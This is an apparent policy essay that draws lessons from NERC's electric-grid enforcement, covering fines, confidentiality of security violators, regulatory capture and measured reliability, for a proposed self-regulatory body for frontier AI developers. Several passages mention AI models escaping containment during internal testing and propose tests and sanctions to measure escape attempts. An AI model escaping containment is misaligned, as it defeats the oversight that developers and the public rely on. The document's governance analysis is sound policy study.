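Letting a violator spend penalty money on grid improvements makes sense for a public utility or a non-profit, because neither has shareholders to bear a fine. Customers would pay, so they may as well get a stronger grid for their money. But this weakens the penalty, because a company that spends $9 million on equipment worth $6 million to it has lost only $3 million. FERC required improvements beyond the standards and beyond the repairs the settlements already demanded, but it can't easily tell what a utility would have bought anyway. An AI developer could exploit this more easily, since it could count safety research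 it had already planned toward its penalty.

### Most violations cost nothing

These cases are exceptions. When Arizona Public Service settled, National Law Review reported that most civil penalties for violating reliability standards had been between $50,000 and $350,000. It also reported that only two other joint investigations by FERC and NERC since 2007 had led to penalties of more than $1 million. One was the FPL investigation, and in the other the utility PacifiCorp paid $3,925,000 after an outage.

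That range leaves out the many violations that carried no fine. In NERC's bulk filing of 2009, 96 percent of the penalties were zero dollars. Compliance exceptions and Find, Fix, Track and Report cases carry no fine either, and most recorded breaches now end in one of these ways. Some cases that go through the full process also end without payment. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* lists a settlement in which the Texas generating company Luminant paid nothing and a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy. The Regional Entity alleged that Entergy staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power.

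Many zero-dollar cases concern late paperwork that the company reported and fixed, so a high share of them does not show that enforcement is weak. The test is whether penalties in serious cases are large enough to deter violations.

### 127 security violations

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its CIP standards but withheld the company's name. Sobczak and Behr (2019), in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, used industry sources to identify it as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. Duke declined to comment.

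The violations dated back to 2015 and included poor software patching and careless handling of laptops that connected to protected equipment. None caused an outage, but NERC concluded that together they posed a serious risk. It blamed a lack of management engagement and accountability, and poor communication between parts of the organization. The company promised to create a central CIP oversight department, involve senior leaders more closely and hold annual compliance drills.

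The previous record penalty for security violations was $2.7 million. Sources told Sobczak and Behr that in that case PG&E had left sensitive grid data exposed on the internet for ten weeks, until an outside hacker warned the company.

The $10 million fine averages about $79,000 per violation. If the company was Duke, whose 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, it took in $10 million in less than four hours. Today's maximum would allow a fine of about $201 million for 127 violations that each lasted one day, and many of these lasted far longer. NERC could therefore have legally imposed a much larger fine but chose not to. A company already spending heavily to repair its security may not need a larger fine, but rivals with similar weaknesses could reasonably conclude that they could afford to delay repairs.

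### Secrecy about who broke the rules

Publicity can hurt a company more than a fine of this size. Investors may sell, state officials may ask why customers are paying for bad management, and executives may lose their jobs. NERC gives up most of this pressure in CIP cases. It names companies that fail to trim trees, but it has long withheld the names of those that break security rules, because the names might help attackers find targets.

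The consumer group Public Citizen challenged this practice and intervened in at least six cybersecurity proceedings at FERC. But a commissioner pointed out in a notice on the $10 million case that FERC's rules provide for outsiders to intervene only when the penalized company asks for a review (FERC (2019)), and the company had not asked for one. A member of the public who thinks a penalty is too small therefore has no sure way to be heard, although the company can always argue for a smaller one.

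In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a compromise. NERC would file a public cover letter naming the company, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty, but would keep the technical details confidential. Public Citizen (2019) welcomed naming the companies but thought the proposal did too little about other cybersecurity problems. In *Comments submitted to FERC on October 28, 2019* (2019), the Foundation for Resilient Societies, which campaigns for a more secure grid, argued that FERC had had fourteen years to build a tough enforcement system and warned of catastrophic blackouts unless it changed.

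In September 2020, FERC and NERC staff reversed their position on naming violators. They now thought that doing so created "substantial risks to the security of the Bulk-Power System" (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations*, 2020) and that these risks outweighed any benefit from transparency (S&P Global, 2020). NERC would ask FERC to treat the entire filing in each CIP case as confidential, and would stop posting even the redacted versions. That is still the practice, so the public now learns less about individual security cases than it did in 2019.

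The security argument for withholding names has some force, because a company that has just admitted to 127 violations probably has others it hasn't found, and its name alone could attract attackers. But the danger shrinks once the company has repaired its systems and an outsider has checked them. NERC could publish the name then, perhaps with a fixed limit of two or three years so that a company couldn't stay unnamed longer by delaying repairs. The confidential status that the staff chose in 2020 lasts up to five years and FERC can renew it, so a company can stay unnamed long after it has fixed everything.

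AI developers would probably ask for similar secrecy about weaknesses in how they protect model weights. An SRO could agree to withhold technical details, but hiding the developer's name would rarely work because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Sobczak and Behr identified Duke within about a week, even though the grid has more than a thousand registered entities. A notice about an "unnamed frontier developer" would also cast suspicion on innocent rivals, who would then have reason to help reporters identify the right one.

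### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the enforcer detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the total cost of the punishment, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. *F* includes legal fees, closer monitoring and damage to the company's reputation as well as the fine. Dividing by *p* gives the smallest punishment that deters. If a utility saves $300,000 by postponing its trimming and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the punishment must cost it more than $1.5 million.

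Most grid fines are far below that. They may still be enough to deter neglect in many cases, because a utility often gains little from it. State commissions generally let the utility charge customers for maintenance, while its shareholders may have to bear a fine, as FPL's did. The formula also fits deliberate choices better than mistakes. The engineer in Miami gained nothing by switching off the second level of protection, and he would not have been thinking about a larger fine, though it might have persuaded his managers to pay for better training.

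Penalties must also give companies a reason to report their own breaches. A company that finds a breach can report it and pay a reduced fine *R*, or keep quiet and risk the full fine *F*. If the chance of detection is *p*, keeping quiet costs *p* × *F* on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *R* is less than that. With a full fine of $1 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, *R* must be below $200,000, a discount of more than 80 percent. The discount must be larger still if audits catch fewer breaches.

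This is a good reason for NERC not to fine companies for small breaches that they report and repair. However, a company that expects to pay almost nothing after reporting a breach has less reason to prevent it. If breaches are more likely to be detected, the enforcer can charge more for reported ones without encouraging companies to hide them. Heavy penalties for concealment have the same effect. NERC's guidelines do increase the penalty for concealment, but concealment is hard to prove, and an AI SRO would need access to companies' internal messages to prove it.

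### The same sums for an AI developer

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day. NERC's maximum penalty for one day of one violation equals about 12 minutes of that revenue.

Revenue is only a rough guide, since deterrence depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer could make an extra $20 million a day in profit by skipping a required test and releasing a model two weeks early. It would gain $280 million. If it thought it had an even chance of being caught, the fine would need to exceed $560 million to deter it. NERC's maximum fine for one violation lasting all 14 days would be $22 million. An enforcer would have to find about 25 separate violations on each of those days to reach $560 million.

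Fines under the existing AI laws vary even more:

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| NERC standards, for comparison | $1,584,648 per violation per day | 12 minutes for each day |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 |
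| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The state fines could matter to a company near SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, but even there $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the largest developers, the main effect of a fine is a public finding that the company broke the law. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, which Governor Hochul negotiated down. The larger fines would not have deterred the developer in the example either.

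The EU's limit on fines rises with a company's revenue. At the third quarter's pace, 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion, enough to outweigh a gain of $280 million even if the chance of detection were only one in five. But the law uses revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 would have a much lower limit. An AI SRO could avoid this by basing its limit on revenue from the most recent four quarters. It could also copy NERC's rule that a penalty should at least remove the gain from the violation. Very large fines, however, would make companies more likely to fight in court and demand a jury.

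### Sanctions other than money

Section 215 allows limits on a company's activities, and NERC can order a company to fix an urgent problem without waiting for a penalty case to finish. Such an order led FPL to agree to have all its dispatchers certified. But nobody can suspend a utility for long, because its customers would lose power. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can usually keep selling its previous model while it waits for permission to release a new one.

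Delaying a release could therefore be an AI SRO's strongest ordinary sanction. If the developer in the example released its model two weeks early and then had to withdraw it for two weeks, it would lose roughly what it had gained. The SRO wouldn't have to estimate the gain, because a delay costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. To deter a developer that expected to escape punishment half the time, the delay would have to be longer than four weeks.

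Delay benefits the developer's competitors, so they should have no say in the decision. It also doesn't directly punish a breach during internal testing, such as OpenAI's at Hugging Face. For such breaches, the SRO would need the power to suspend the tests, or to limit which systems a model could reach, until the developer had shown that its containment worked.

For less serious breaches, extra testing would usually be enough. An SRO could require a developer that failed a containment check to repeat it before every major test for a year, at its own expense and with an outside evaluator present. This would take the company time and money and make a future escape less likely, much as FPL's extra engineers and outside audit made another Florida blackout less likely. FPL's pay rule is also worth copying. If executives lose part of their bonus when the company hides an incident, the sanction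 falls on the people who decide whether to report it, and it doesn't have to be large compared with the company's revenue.

Losing certification would hurt a developer only if someone required the certificate. Federal agencies could require it when they buy models, and insurers and large business customers could widen the effect by asking for it too.

Expulsion depends even more on the law behind it. FINRA's expulsions are severe because a broker must belong to FINRA to do business with the public. If SAFA expelled a developer while membership was voluntary, the developer would lose some standing but would no longer have to follow SAFA's rules. An SRO with no other sanction would have to either tolerate a serious breach or stop supervising the company responsible.

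## Who controls the regulator

An SRO can have strong sanctions and never use them. A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it regulates, or the strongest firms in that industry. This can happen without bribery, because officials who get their information, colleagues and perhaps their next job from one industry can gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable. An SRO is more exposed to capture than a government agency is, because the industry also pays for it and has a say in who runs it.

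### Trustees, members and money

Congress required NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates and still represent them, so NERC divides the work between two bodies. Twelve trustees, who may not work for those companies, adopt or reject standards and approve the budget before it goes to FERC. A Member Representatives Committee, with two delegates from each of ten sectors, elects the trustees and advises them.

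Industry representatives also monitor NERC through a Compliance and Certification Committee, which, according to First and Faugust, checks whether NERC follows its own Rules of Procedure and can mediate between NERC and the Regional Entities. The committee helps protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but its members have little reason to complain that NERC is too lenient. Congress was less strict about the Regional Entities, which do most of the auditing, and let industry representatives sit on their boards.

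NERC divides its costs among the utilities that deliver power, roughly in proportion to the electricity their customers use. A utility can't withhold its share in retaliation for an audit. NERC's budget exceeded $100 million in 2025, which is well under a dollar for each person the grid serves.

### The case that incumbents run NERC

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), makes the fullest argument that NERC favors established companies. It points out that industry delegates elect the trustees and that many trustees come from the industry. The board it describes included former utility engineers and chief executives, and a former president of a Regional Entity. Senior staff have similar backgrounds. Jim Robb, who became NERC's chief executive in 2018, had run the western Regional Entity and before that worked for utilities.

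Their more original point concerns the ballots on standards, in which a company may vote in every segment for which it qualifies. A large utility that owns power plants and lines and serves customers can vote in three segments, while a wind or solar developer can usually vote only in the generators' segment. The first two columns below show who had registered to vote when Macey and colleagues wrote. The third applies NERC's weighting formula, assuming that everyone votes.

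| Segment | Voters | Share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 125 | 13% |
| Generators | 117 | 13% |
| Utilities that serve customers | 105 | 13% |
| Brokers and marketers | 66 | 13% |
| Utilities that depend on others' transmission lines | 34 | 13% |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 11% |
| Regional Entities and similar bodies | 7 | 9% |
| Large electricity users | 5 | 7% |
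| Small electricity users | 3 | 4% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 4% |

A standard needs two-thirds of the vote to pass. If the transmission owners, generators and customer-serving utilities all opposed one and everyone else supported it, it would get about 61 percent and fail. Large utilities don't fill those three segments alone, so they would need some allies to block a standard. Macey and colleagues think large utilities usually have these allies, because they are influential in the regional grid operators and Regional Entities, which also vote.

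Electricity users and government bodies together make up 2 percent of the voters but have about 14 percent of the weighted vote. NERC reduces the weight of segments with fewer than ten voters, which stops two or three companies from controlling a whole segment. Without that rule, users and government bodies would have 30 percent. Consumer groups could regain the lost weight by registering more voters, but few of them have engineers to spare for the work.

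Macey and colleagues argue that this structure affects the rules NERC writes. NERC has warned for years about new risks from extreme weather and from wind and solar power, but binding standards followed slowly. For example, a NERC task force published recommendations in 2009 for a grid with much more renewable power, and in 2022 FERC was still ordering NERC to register many of the renewable plants. Four law professors make the same complaint about the regional grid operators in a related article, summarized in pv magazine USA's *Give distributed resources a greater role in grid reliability* (2024).

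Slowness alone is weak evidence of capture. Macey and colleagues also judge NERC partly by whether it helps the country move to clean energy, which Section 215 doesn't ask it to do. The delay over wind and solar plants is better evidence, because their sudden shutdowns threatened reliability. But the standard on these shutdowns, which failed several ballots in 2024, would have mainly imposed costs on wind, solar and battery plants. Their owners also had a financial reason to vote against it, so utilities protecting their older plants are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

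### Expertise and the supervisor

NERC's defenders argue mostly that the industry knows more about the grid than FERC does. The dispute peaked on 18 March 2010, when FERC issued several orders that showed its disappointment with NERC. One gave NERC six months to submit a standard on managing swings in the grid's frequency. People in the industry called the orders the "March Massacre". At a conference that July, John Anderson, who represented large industrial electricity users, said that FERC would never match the depth of the industry's knowledge and shouldn't try.

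FERC Commissioner Marc Spitzer asked whether people were confusing technical disagreements with a stalemate over policy. The two should be kept separate. Engineers know best how cold a turbine can get before it fails, but they can't settle from that knowledge how much its owner should spend to prevent a failure that mostly harms other people. Similarly, AI researchers are the right people to judge whether a containment test works, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear.

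Macey and colleagues accept that expertise is the strongest argument for NERC, and would keep the organization in some form. FERC has had trouble paying engineers enough to attract them from industry. An AI agency would have a harder time, because a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, according to Thomas.

The trustees have also shown some independence. For example, they sent the winter standard to FERC despite votes against it from the industry, whose delegates had elected them. But they could do that only because FERC had ordered the standard. A supervisor also has to be willing to use its powers, and Macey and colleagues think FERC has often been timid.

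Proposed reforms include filling about a third of the board with members of the public chosen by voters or officials, having NERC redraw the voting segments to match today's industry, and having a committee of federal and state officials, or the Government Accountability Office, regularly review NERC's performance. FERC could insist on the board changes by threatening to withdraw NERC's certification.

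The review would be the easiest to copy for AI, because it needs no power over anyone. Letting government officials appoint board members could strengthen a claim that the SRO is really part of the government, which would raise constitutional problems, but a reviewer that only publishes its findings would not strengthen that claim.

### When the enforcer also runs the grid

Some Regional Entities once had a more direct conflict of interest. The western one, WECC, audited utilities and also ran the control centers that monitored the western grid. Failures in its control rooms contributed to the 2011 Southwest blackout, and it later agreed to the largest of the resulting penalties. In February 2014, while that case was still open, WECC moved the control centers to a new company, Peak Reliability, and kept the auditing. Peak closed at the end of 2019, after California's grid operator and others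 took over its work, but enforcement in the West continued as before.

FERC found that WECC had run its control centers badly, but did not find that it had been lenient with any utility. The blackout still made WECC's conflict of interest obvious, because an honest inquiry into what the utilities did that afternoon would have led its investigators to their own colleagues, who were supposed to warn those utilities. FERC and NERC could investigate WECC because both had authority over it, but a voluntary AI body with no supervisor would have to investigate itself.

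The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the transmission grid and the electricity market in much of the central United States, had a similar arrangement. It housed a Regional Entity, with separate trustees, that audited the pool's own member utilities. Welton's *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era* calls the structure of several regional grid operators, including the pool, "ripe for abuse by a small number of powerful incumbents." In 2018 FERC approved the end of the pool's Regional Entity, and its registered entities moved to neighboring Regional Entities. Florida's Regional Entity, which also coordinated the state's grid, gave up enforcement in 2019.

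No blackout prompted the change at the Southwest Power Pool. Conflict of interest was probably not the only reason for it, since the pool's grid had also outgrown the area its Regional Entity covered. But the case does show that outsiders can't easily tell whether an organization's internal walls keep its auditors independent. Even fair auditors may have trouble convincing a utility or the public that they are fair while their parent organization does business with the companies they audit.

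Closing a Regional Entity was fairly simple because others could take over the oversight of its companies. A single national AI body would have no substitute, so its founders need to separate these roles at the start. If SAFA itself tested and passed a model that later did serious harm, its investigators would have to ask whether their own colleagues had missed something.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests dividing the work among separately funded bodies. One would define what counts as safe, another would build shared testing equipment, and others would carry out the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the equipment, but none of their money would go to the body that writes the definitions.

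### What finance adds

The clearest case of capture in an American SRO involves FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes for 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, the market the association ran. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The gap was the dealers' profit, and competition should have narrowed it.

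The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association then gave public representatives a majority on its board. Two outsiders had found a suspicious pattern in price records, although the association was responsible for overseeing that market. Outsiders would be less likely to catch a lenient AI SRO, because the most important evidence about frontier models stays inside the companies.

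FINRA has kept the public majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Macey and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Benjamin Edwards, who argues that people with strong ties to finance nonetheless dominate the board. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of the seats. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, and its report needs confirmation.

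In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that an SRO could play a narrow part in governing AI but not that it could replace public regulation. He worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Steele works for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank whose president had argued a week earlier that AI companies should not govern themselves.

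Two examples from the 2008 crisis support him. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares AI companies funding their own evaluators to this arrangement. The SEC also supervised the largest investment banks through a program they could choose whether to join. The SEC chairman ended it in September 2008, saying that voluntary regulation did not work.

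In both cases the companies could opt out of oversight. Utilities can't opt out of NERC's oversight, and brokers can't opt out of FINRA's if they want to stay in business. Steele's argument is therefore strongest against SAFA as its founders planned it in September, and weaker against an SRO with compulsory membership and a supervisor.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel", but he accepted that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he said the real dispute was about who should write the rules, who can take part and whom they protect.

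Cohere competes with these labs, so it has an interest in discrediting them, but the concern is reasonable. Rules can hurt smaller rivals even if nobody intends it. If an annual audit cost $10 million, Anthropic could cover it with less than 90 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a startup with annual revenue of $100 million would need more than five weeks.

Capture is a greater concern when an SRO has only a handful of members. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, raises this concern even though it supports an SRO. If the six signatories of the White House accord formed an SRO and needed a two-thirds vote to pass a rule, any three could block it. On the grid, generators, traders and large factories often want different things, and no three companies can decide a ballot.

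Rivalry among the labs might help enforcement, because each would want the others inspected. Thomas expects that enforcing almost any rule would benefit some developer. But the Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, and they found it more profitable not to seek enforcement against each other.

*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a forum post presenting Thomas's original proposal, offers another reply to the capture charge. It points out that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and argues that an SRO would replace this with a formal public process. That would be an improvement if the SRO published its drafts, votes and objections, as NERC does, but not if it were a closed group of three companies, which would only give them another place to meet.

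### Who draws the line

The members of an AI SRO could also misuse the threshold for mandatory membership. They could set it low, so that startups had to pay for audits designed for large companies, or high enough to keep smaller developers from voting on rules that would affect the whole market. Hoefer, like Thomas, would not let the members set the threshold.

The government can misuse a threshold too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the order let officials classify the tests that determine which models it covers, and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The administration did not plan to publish the finished framework. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies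 were present when officials discussed it.

The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models. That would spare their developers a review, but some feared that customers would choose closed models that looked "government-approved". An excluded company can't tell whether officials left it out for good reasons or to please a competitor. A politicized supervisor could exclude a company that had criticized the president, or make an exception for an ally. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the supervisor to publish the threshold and its reasons, and by letting companies challenge both in court.

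Supervision tends to expand even without political motives. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC increasingly came to determine what securities SROs do, and calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation. Closer supervision makes capture by the industry less likely, but it also gives a president who captures the supervisor more control over the SRO.

Hoefer would have the whole system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would then have to look at whether the SRO had become a cartel. But a deadline gives developers a reason to delay and lobby, and if Congress failed to act in time, even rules that were working would lapse.

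### Testing Thomas's design

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry. This stops industry governors from outvoting everyone else, but the protection depends on what "independent" means. FINRA's test is whether a person has a material business relationship with a member. A professor whose laboratory uses computing time donated by a developer might pass or fail, depending on how strictly the SRO applied the test. Someone who hoped to join a developer the following year would pass. Barring governors from working for a developer for two years after they leave the board would deal with that second problem, but the SRO would lose some good candidates.

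Member developers would elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat. Thomas wants to make it harder for one company to push rules that help it alone. FINRA's ten industry seats would be too many for an AI body, since only six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose there were five seats and six members. If every member voted on every seat, any four that agreed could fill all five. Some members might well vote together. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. If each member instead had a single vote, any two smaller developers could guarantee themselves a seat by voting for the same candidate.

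Foreign developers would have to obey the rules in the United States but could not vote on them. Thomas argues that foreigners can't get the security clearances that some tests require, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. These arguments are hard to apply to Cohere, because Canada, its home country, already shares a grid regulator with the United States. The plan as it stands confirms part of Gomez's complaint, but the SRO could let developers from allied countries vote on ordinary standards and keep them out of classified tests.

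A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Industry therefore couldn't put an ally in an independent seat by itself, which makes the design safer in this respect than NERC's, where industry delegates elect the trustees. Governors' terms would overlap and last more than four years, so a president couldn't replace the whole board in one presidential term.

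Industry could still keep out its toughest critics. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three of the five industry governors could reject every candidate they thought too strict. If they left two independent seats empty, the two sides would tie at five each. Independent governors should therefore stay in office until their successors arrive, so that industry gains nothing by rejecting candidates. A president could try the same tactic with the supervisor's veto, and the same rule would limit the damage.

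Thomas proposes funding the SRO through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which they would pass on to their customers, much like the charge on electricity users that funds NERC. No developer could then threaten to stop paying after a bad audit. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as a share of spending on computing, so a hostile supervisor couldn't use its budget review to underfund the SRO. The levy would have to cover the computing that companies such as Google supply to themselves, or the largest developers could avoid much of it.

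A levy would still not meet the Council on Foreign Relations paper's requirement that no AI company's money reach the people who define safety, because developers are among the largest buyers of computing power. That requirement is probably stricter than necessary if payment is compulsory and the payers can't choose who does the work. Thomas's proposal to also borrow staff from the developers to help draft the rules is a harder problem. They would bring current knowledge, but they would return to employers who have to follow those rules. The SRO could let them advise on a draft and have its own employees write the final text.

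## Whether binding rules made the grid safer and changed behaviour

By December 2026, NERC's standards had been binding for more than 19 years. North America has had no repeat of the 2003 blackout in that time, and NERC reports that several kinds of failure have become rarer. But the grid also changed in many other ways over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the rules caused.

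### Blackouts before and after 2007

*Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), by the engineers Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar, provides the best independent baseline. It analyzes the disturbances that utilities reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006, when the American rules were still voluntary. It finds that large blackouts did not become less frequent, even after adjusting for growth in population and demand and excluding small events, which companies had reported inconsistently.

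They also confirmed that blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, which means huge blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. They estimated that the worst blackout in a century would cut off about 186,000 megawatts, three times as much as in 2003. A few enormous events therefore account for much of the harm, and any decade's record depends heavily on whether it included one.

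Between the 1965 blackout and June 2007, when the standards became binding, four cascades (in 1965, 1977, 1996 and 2003) each cut power to at least seven million people. No cascade has done so since. But even if such cascades had continued at the same average rate of about one a decade, there would be about a 15 percent chance of seeing none in the following 19 and a half years. The count also depends on the definition, since it excludes the 2021 Texas outages, in which operators deliberately cut off millions of people to prevent a cascade.

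NERC's detailed database of transmission outages starts in 2008, after the rules became binding, so it can't settle whether they made the grid safer. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, by the compliance consultant James Stanton, relies on a NERC measure of events that cut off customers for reasons other than weather, which NERC considered to be improving in 2016. Stanton also points to the drop in the load lost each year since 2003, but that year's blackout was the largest in the continent's history, so almost any later period would look better by comparison.

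### What NERC measures now

NERC publishes an annual State of Reliability report, which mostly compares the latest year with the four before it. The table combines the report's main measures with figures from recent winter storms.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Why the rules may not explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of protective operations that went wrong | 6.4% (2020) | 5.6% (2024) | The equipment also operated more often |
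| Hours in which operators cut off customers because of a power shortage | 22 (2020), 71 (2021) | 0.4 (2024) | A few storms account for most of the hours |
| Major events not caused by weather | 0 (2020) | 1 (2024) | Too few to show a trend |
| Conventional generators' forced outage rate | 7–8% (historical norm) | 9.2% (2025) | Coal plants are old and now start and stop more often |
| Peak generation lost in a winter storm | 90,500 MW (December 2022) | 71,022 MW (January 2025) | The storms differed |

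The first measure is how often the relays and other devices that disconnect faulty equipment "misoperate", meaning that they fail to act, act too late or act when they shouldn't. Misoperations tend to make outages worse, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,170 misoperations in 18,296 operations in 2020 and 1,085 in 19,370 operations in 2024.

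Misoperations fell by 7 percent while total operations rose by 6 percent, so nearly half of the improvement in the misoperation rate comes from the equipment operating more often. How often it operates depends partly on the weather, because storms cause faults that the equipment correctly isolates. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 7.4 to 12.3 percent. NERC attributes the increase in misoperations there partly to flooding, but also to one company changing what it reported.

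A misoperation rate also does not measure how serious the failures are. WECC judged the western grid's 4.3 percent rate in the last quarter of 2025 favorable, although the more harmful kind of misoperation was more common than usual.

The figures on load lost depend on a handful of storms. NERC's data on the energy that customers went without during shortages also seem to contain a mistake. They show 828 gigawatt-hours for 2020. Over 22 hours, that would be an average cut of almost 38,000 megawatts, nearly twice the largest cut in Texas in 2021.

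NERC claims more about large transmission outages than these numbers support. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* calls the transmission system "demonstrably more reliable and resilient" because outages have become shorter and less severe and the system recovers faster. Even if that is true, enforcement may not be the reason. After two hurricanes in 2024, for example, nearly 50,000 workers from at least 34 states helped restore power, although NERC's standards don't require utilities to lend each other crews.

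Other changes may make the rules look worse than they are. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's 2026 report, conventional generators were out of service because of breakdowns more often than in the past. Utility Dive reports that most large coal units are over 40 years old, and that neither they nor the large gas plants were built for the frequent starting and stopping that some areas now require. Coal's share of the capacity available at peak demand fell from 28.5 percent in 2014 to 16.9 percent in 2024, while solar capacity rose from 5.4 to 71.6 gigawatts. Because the grid has changed this much, a higher breakdown rate doesn't show that the standards failed.

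### Winter rules as a test

The cold-weather standards allow a sharper comparison because they address one cause of failure and took effect recently. In the December 2022 storm, before any of them were binding, unplanned outages peaked at 90,500 megawatts, according to *risk 3 generation outages during extreme cold weather*, a page by MRO, the Regional Entity for much of the Midwest. In January 2025, with two sets of requirements in force, outages peaked at 71,022 megawatts and operators did not have to cut off any customers, according to a joint review by NERC and FERC.

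Outages were therefore 22 percent lower at the peak. However, NERC (2025) also found that generators' forced outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were "consistent with historical performance". Both findings can be true because insulating a plant's pipes should make it fail less often on the coldest nights, but won't stop a worn-out turbine from failing in mild weather. The improvement appeared where the rules should have had the most effect, which is modest evidence that they helped.

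Factors other than the rules also helped in January 2025. Utility Dive reports that gas and electricity companies communicated better than in earlier storms, that several grid operators took precautions sooner, and that batteries helped some of them. These factors help explain why nobody had to lose power, but only the better coordination over gas supplies might also explain why fewer plants broke down.

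Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that better preparation and power from neighboring regions were important in avoiding planned blackouts during storms in early 2026. Unplanned outages fell sharply only compared with older storms. FERC describes them as comparable in size to those of January 2025, so the second winter brought no obvious further gain. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that the problems had still brought the system "close to the edge". Walton (2026), in *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*, reports that Robb warned in November of serious risks for the coming winter.

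Comparing companies that became subject to a rule at different times would be more informative than comparing storms. Suppose one group of plants must prepare for winter a year before another. During that year, cold-weather failures fall from 10 to 6 percent of capacity in the first group and from 10 to 9 percent in the second. Weather and new technology affected both groups, so the rule probably caused about three points of the first group's four-point improvement.

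Texas offers a rough test of whether binding rules make a grid safer. It required its power plants to prepare for winter from December 2021, 16 months before NERC's first requirements took effect. When a winter storm hit between those dates, in December 2022, Texas avoided rolling blackouts, while the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, which did not yet have such a federal rule to follow, had to cut off customers. But the freeze in Texas was milder and shorter than in 2021, so this comparison needs data on how individual plants performed at a given temperature.

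The western contracts of the 1990s could support a similar study, because some companies faced fines for breaking rules that their neighbors could still ignore. The recent registration of smaller wind and solar plants could too, but earlier data are missing for many solar plants because NERC's database of generator performance only began to include solar in 2024. An AI SRO should avoid this problem by collecting incident reports from every developer in the same format for some months before its rules become binding.

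Even with good data, six developers would be too few for a convincing comparison between companies. Unless delay would be reckless, the SRO could instead phase in a new containment rule across test environments in random order and count the successful escape attempts in each. It could learn within months whether the rule worked.

The grid rules don't need to have a large effect to be worth their cost. Stanton estimates that managing compliance costs a small company $40,000 to $50,000 and a large company hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 1,400 companies spent an average of $200,000 a year, their spending and NERC's budget would total about $400 million a year, not counting the Regional Entities or new equipment. If another blackout like the one in 2003 would cost $7 billion, the middle of the American estimates, preventing one every 17 or 18 years would cover that expense. The record is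 consistent with an effect of that size, but also with a much smaller one.

### Documents and reliability

The rules changed how companies spend their time. Stanton writes that utilities learned in their first audits that they had to document their processes as well as explain them. Managers often handed the work to junior engineers or health and safety staff without fully understanding what they were asking for. A company that treats compliance this way can pass an audit without its control-room operators doing anything differently.

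First and Faugust describe a 2011 draft paper from a NERC committee, with 18 recommendations for letting companies focus more on reliability and less on administration. FERC saw more value in documents, arguing in 2010 that they make it possible to audit compliance and may also keep a company focused on the performance a standard requires.

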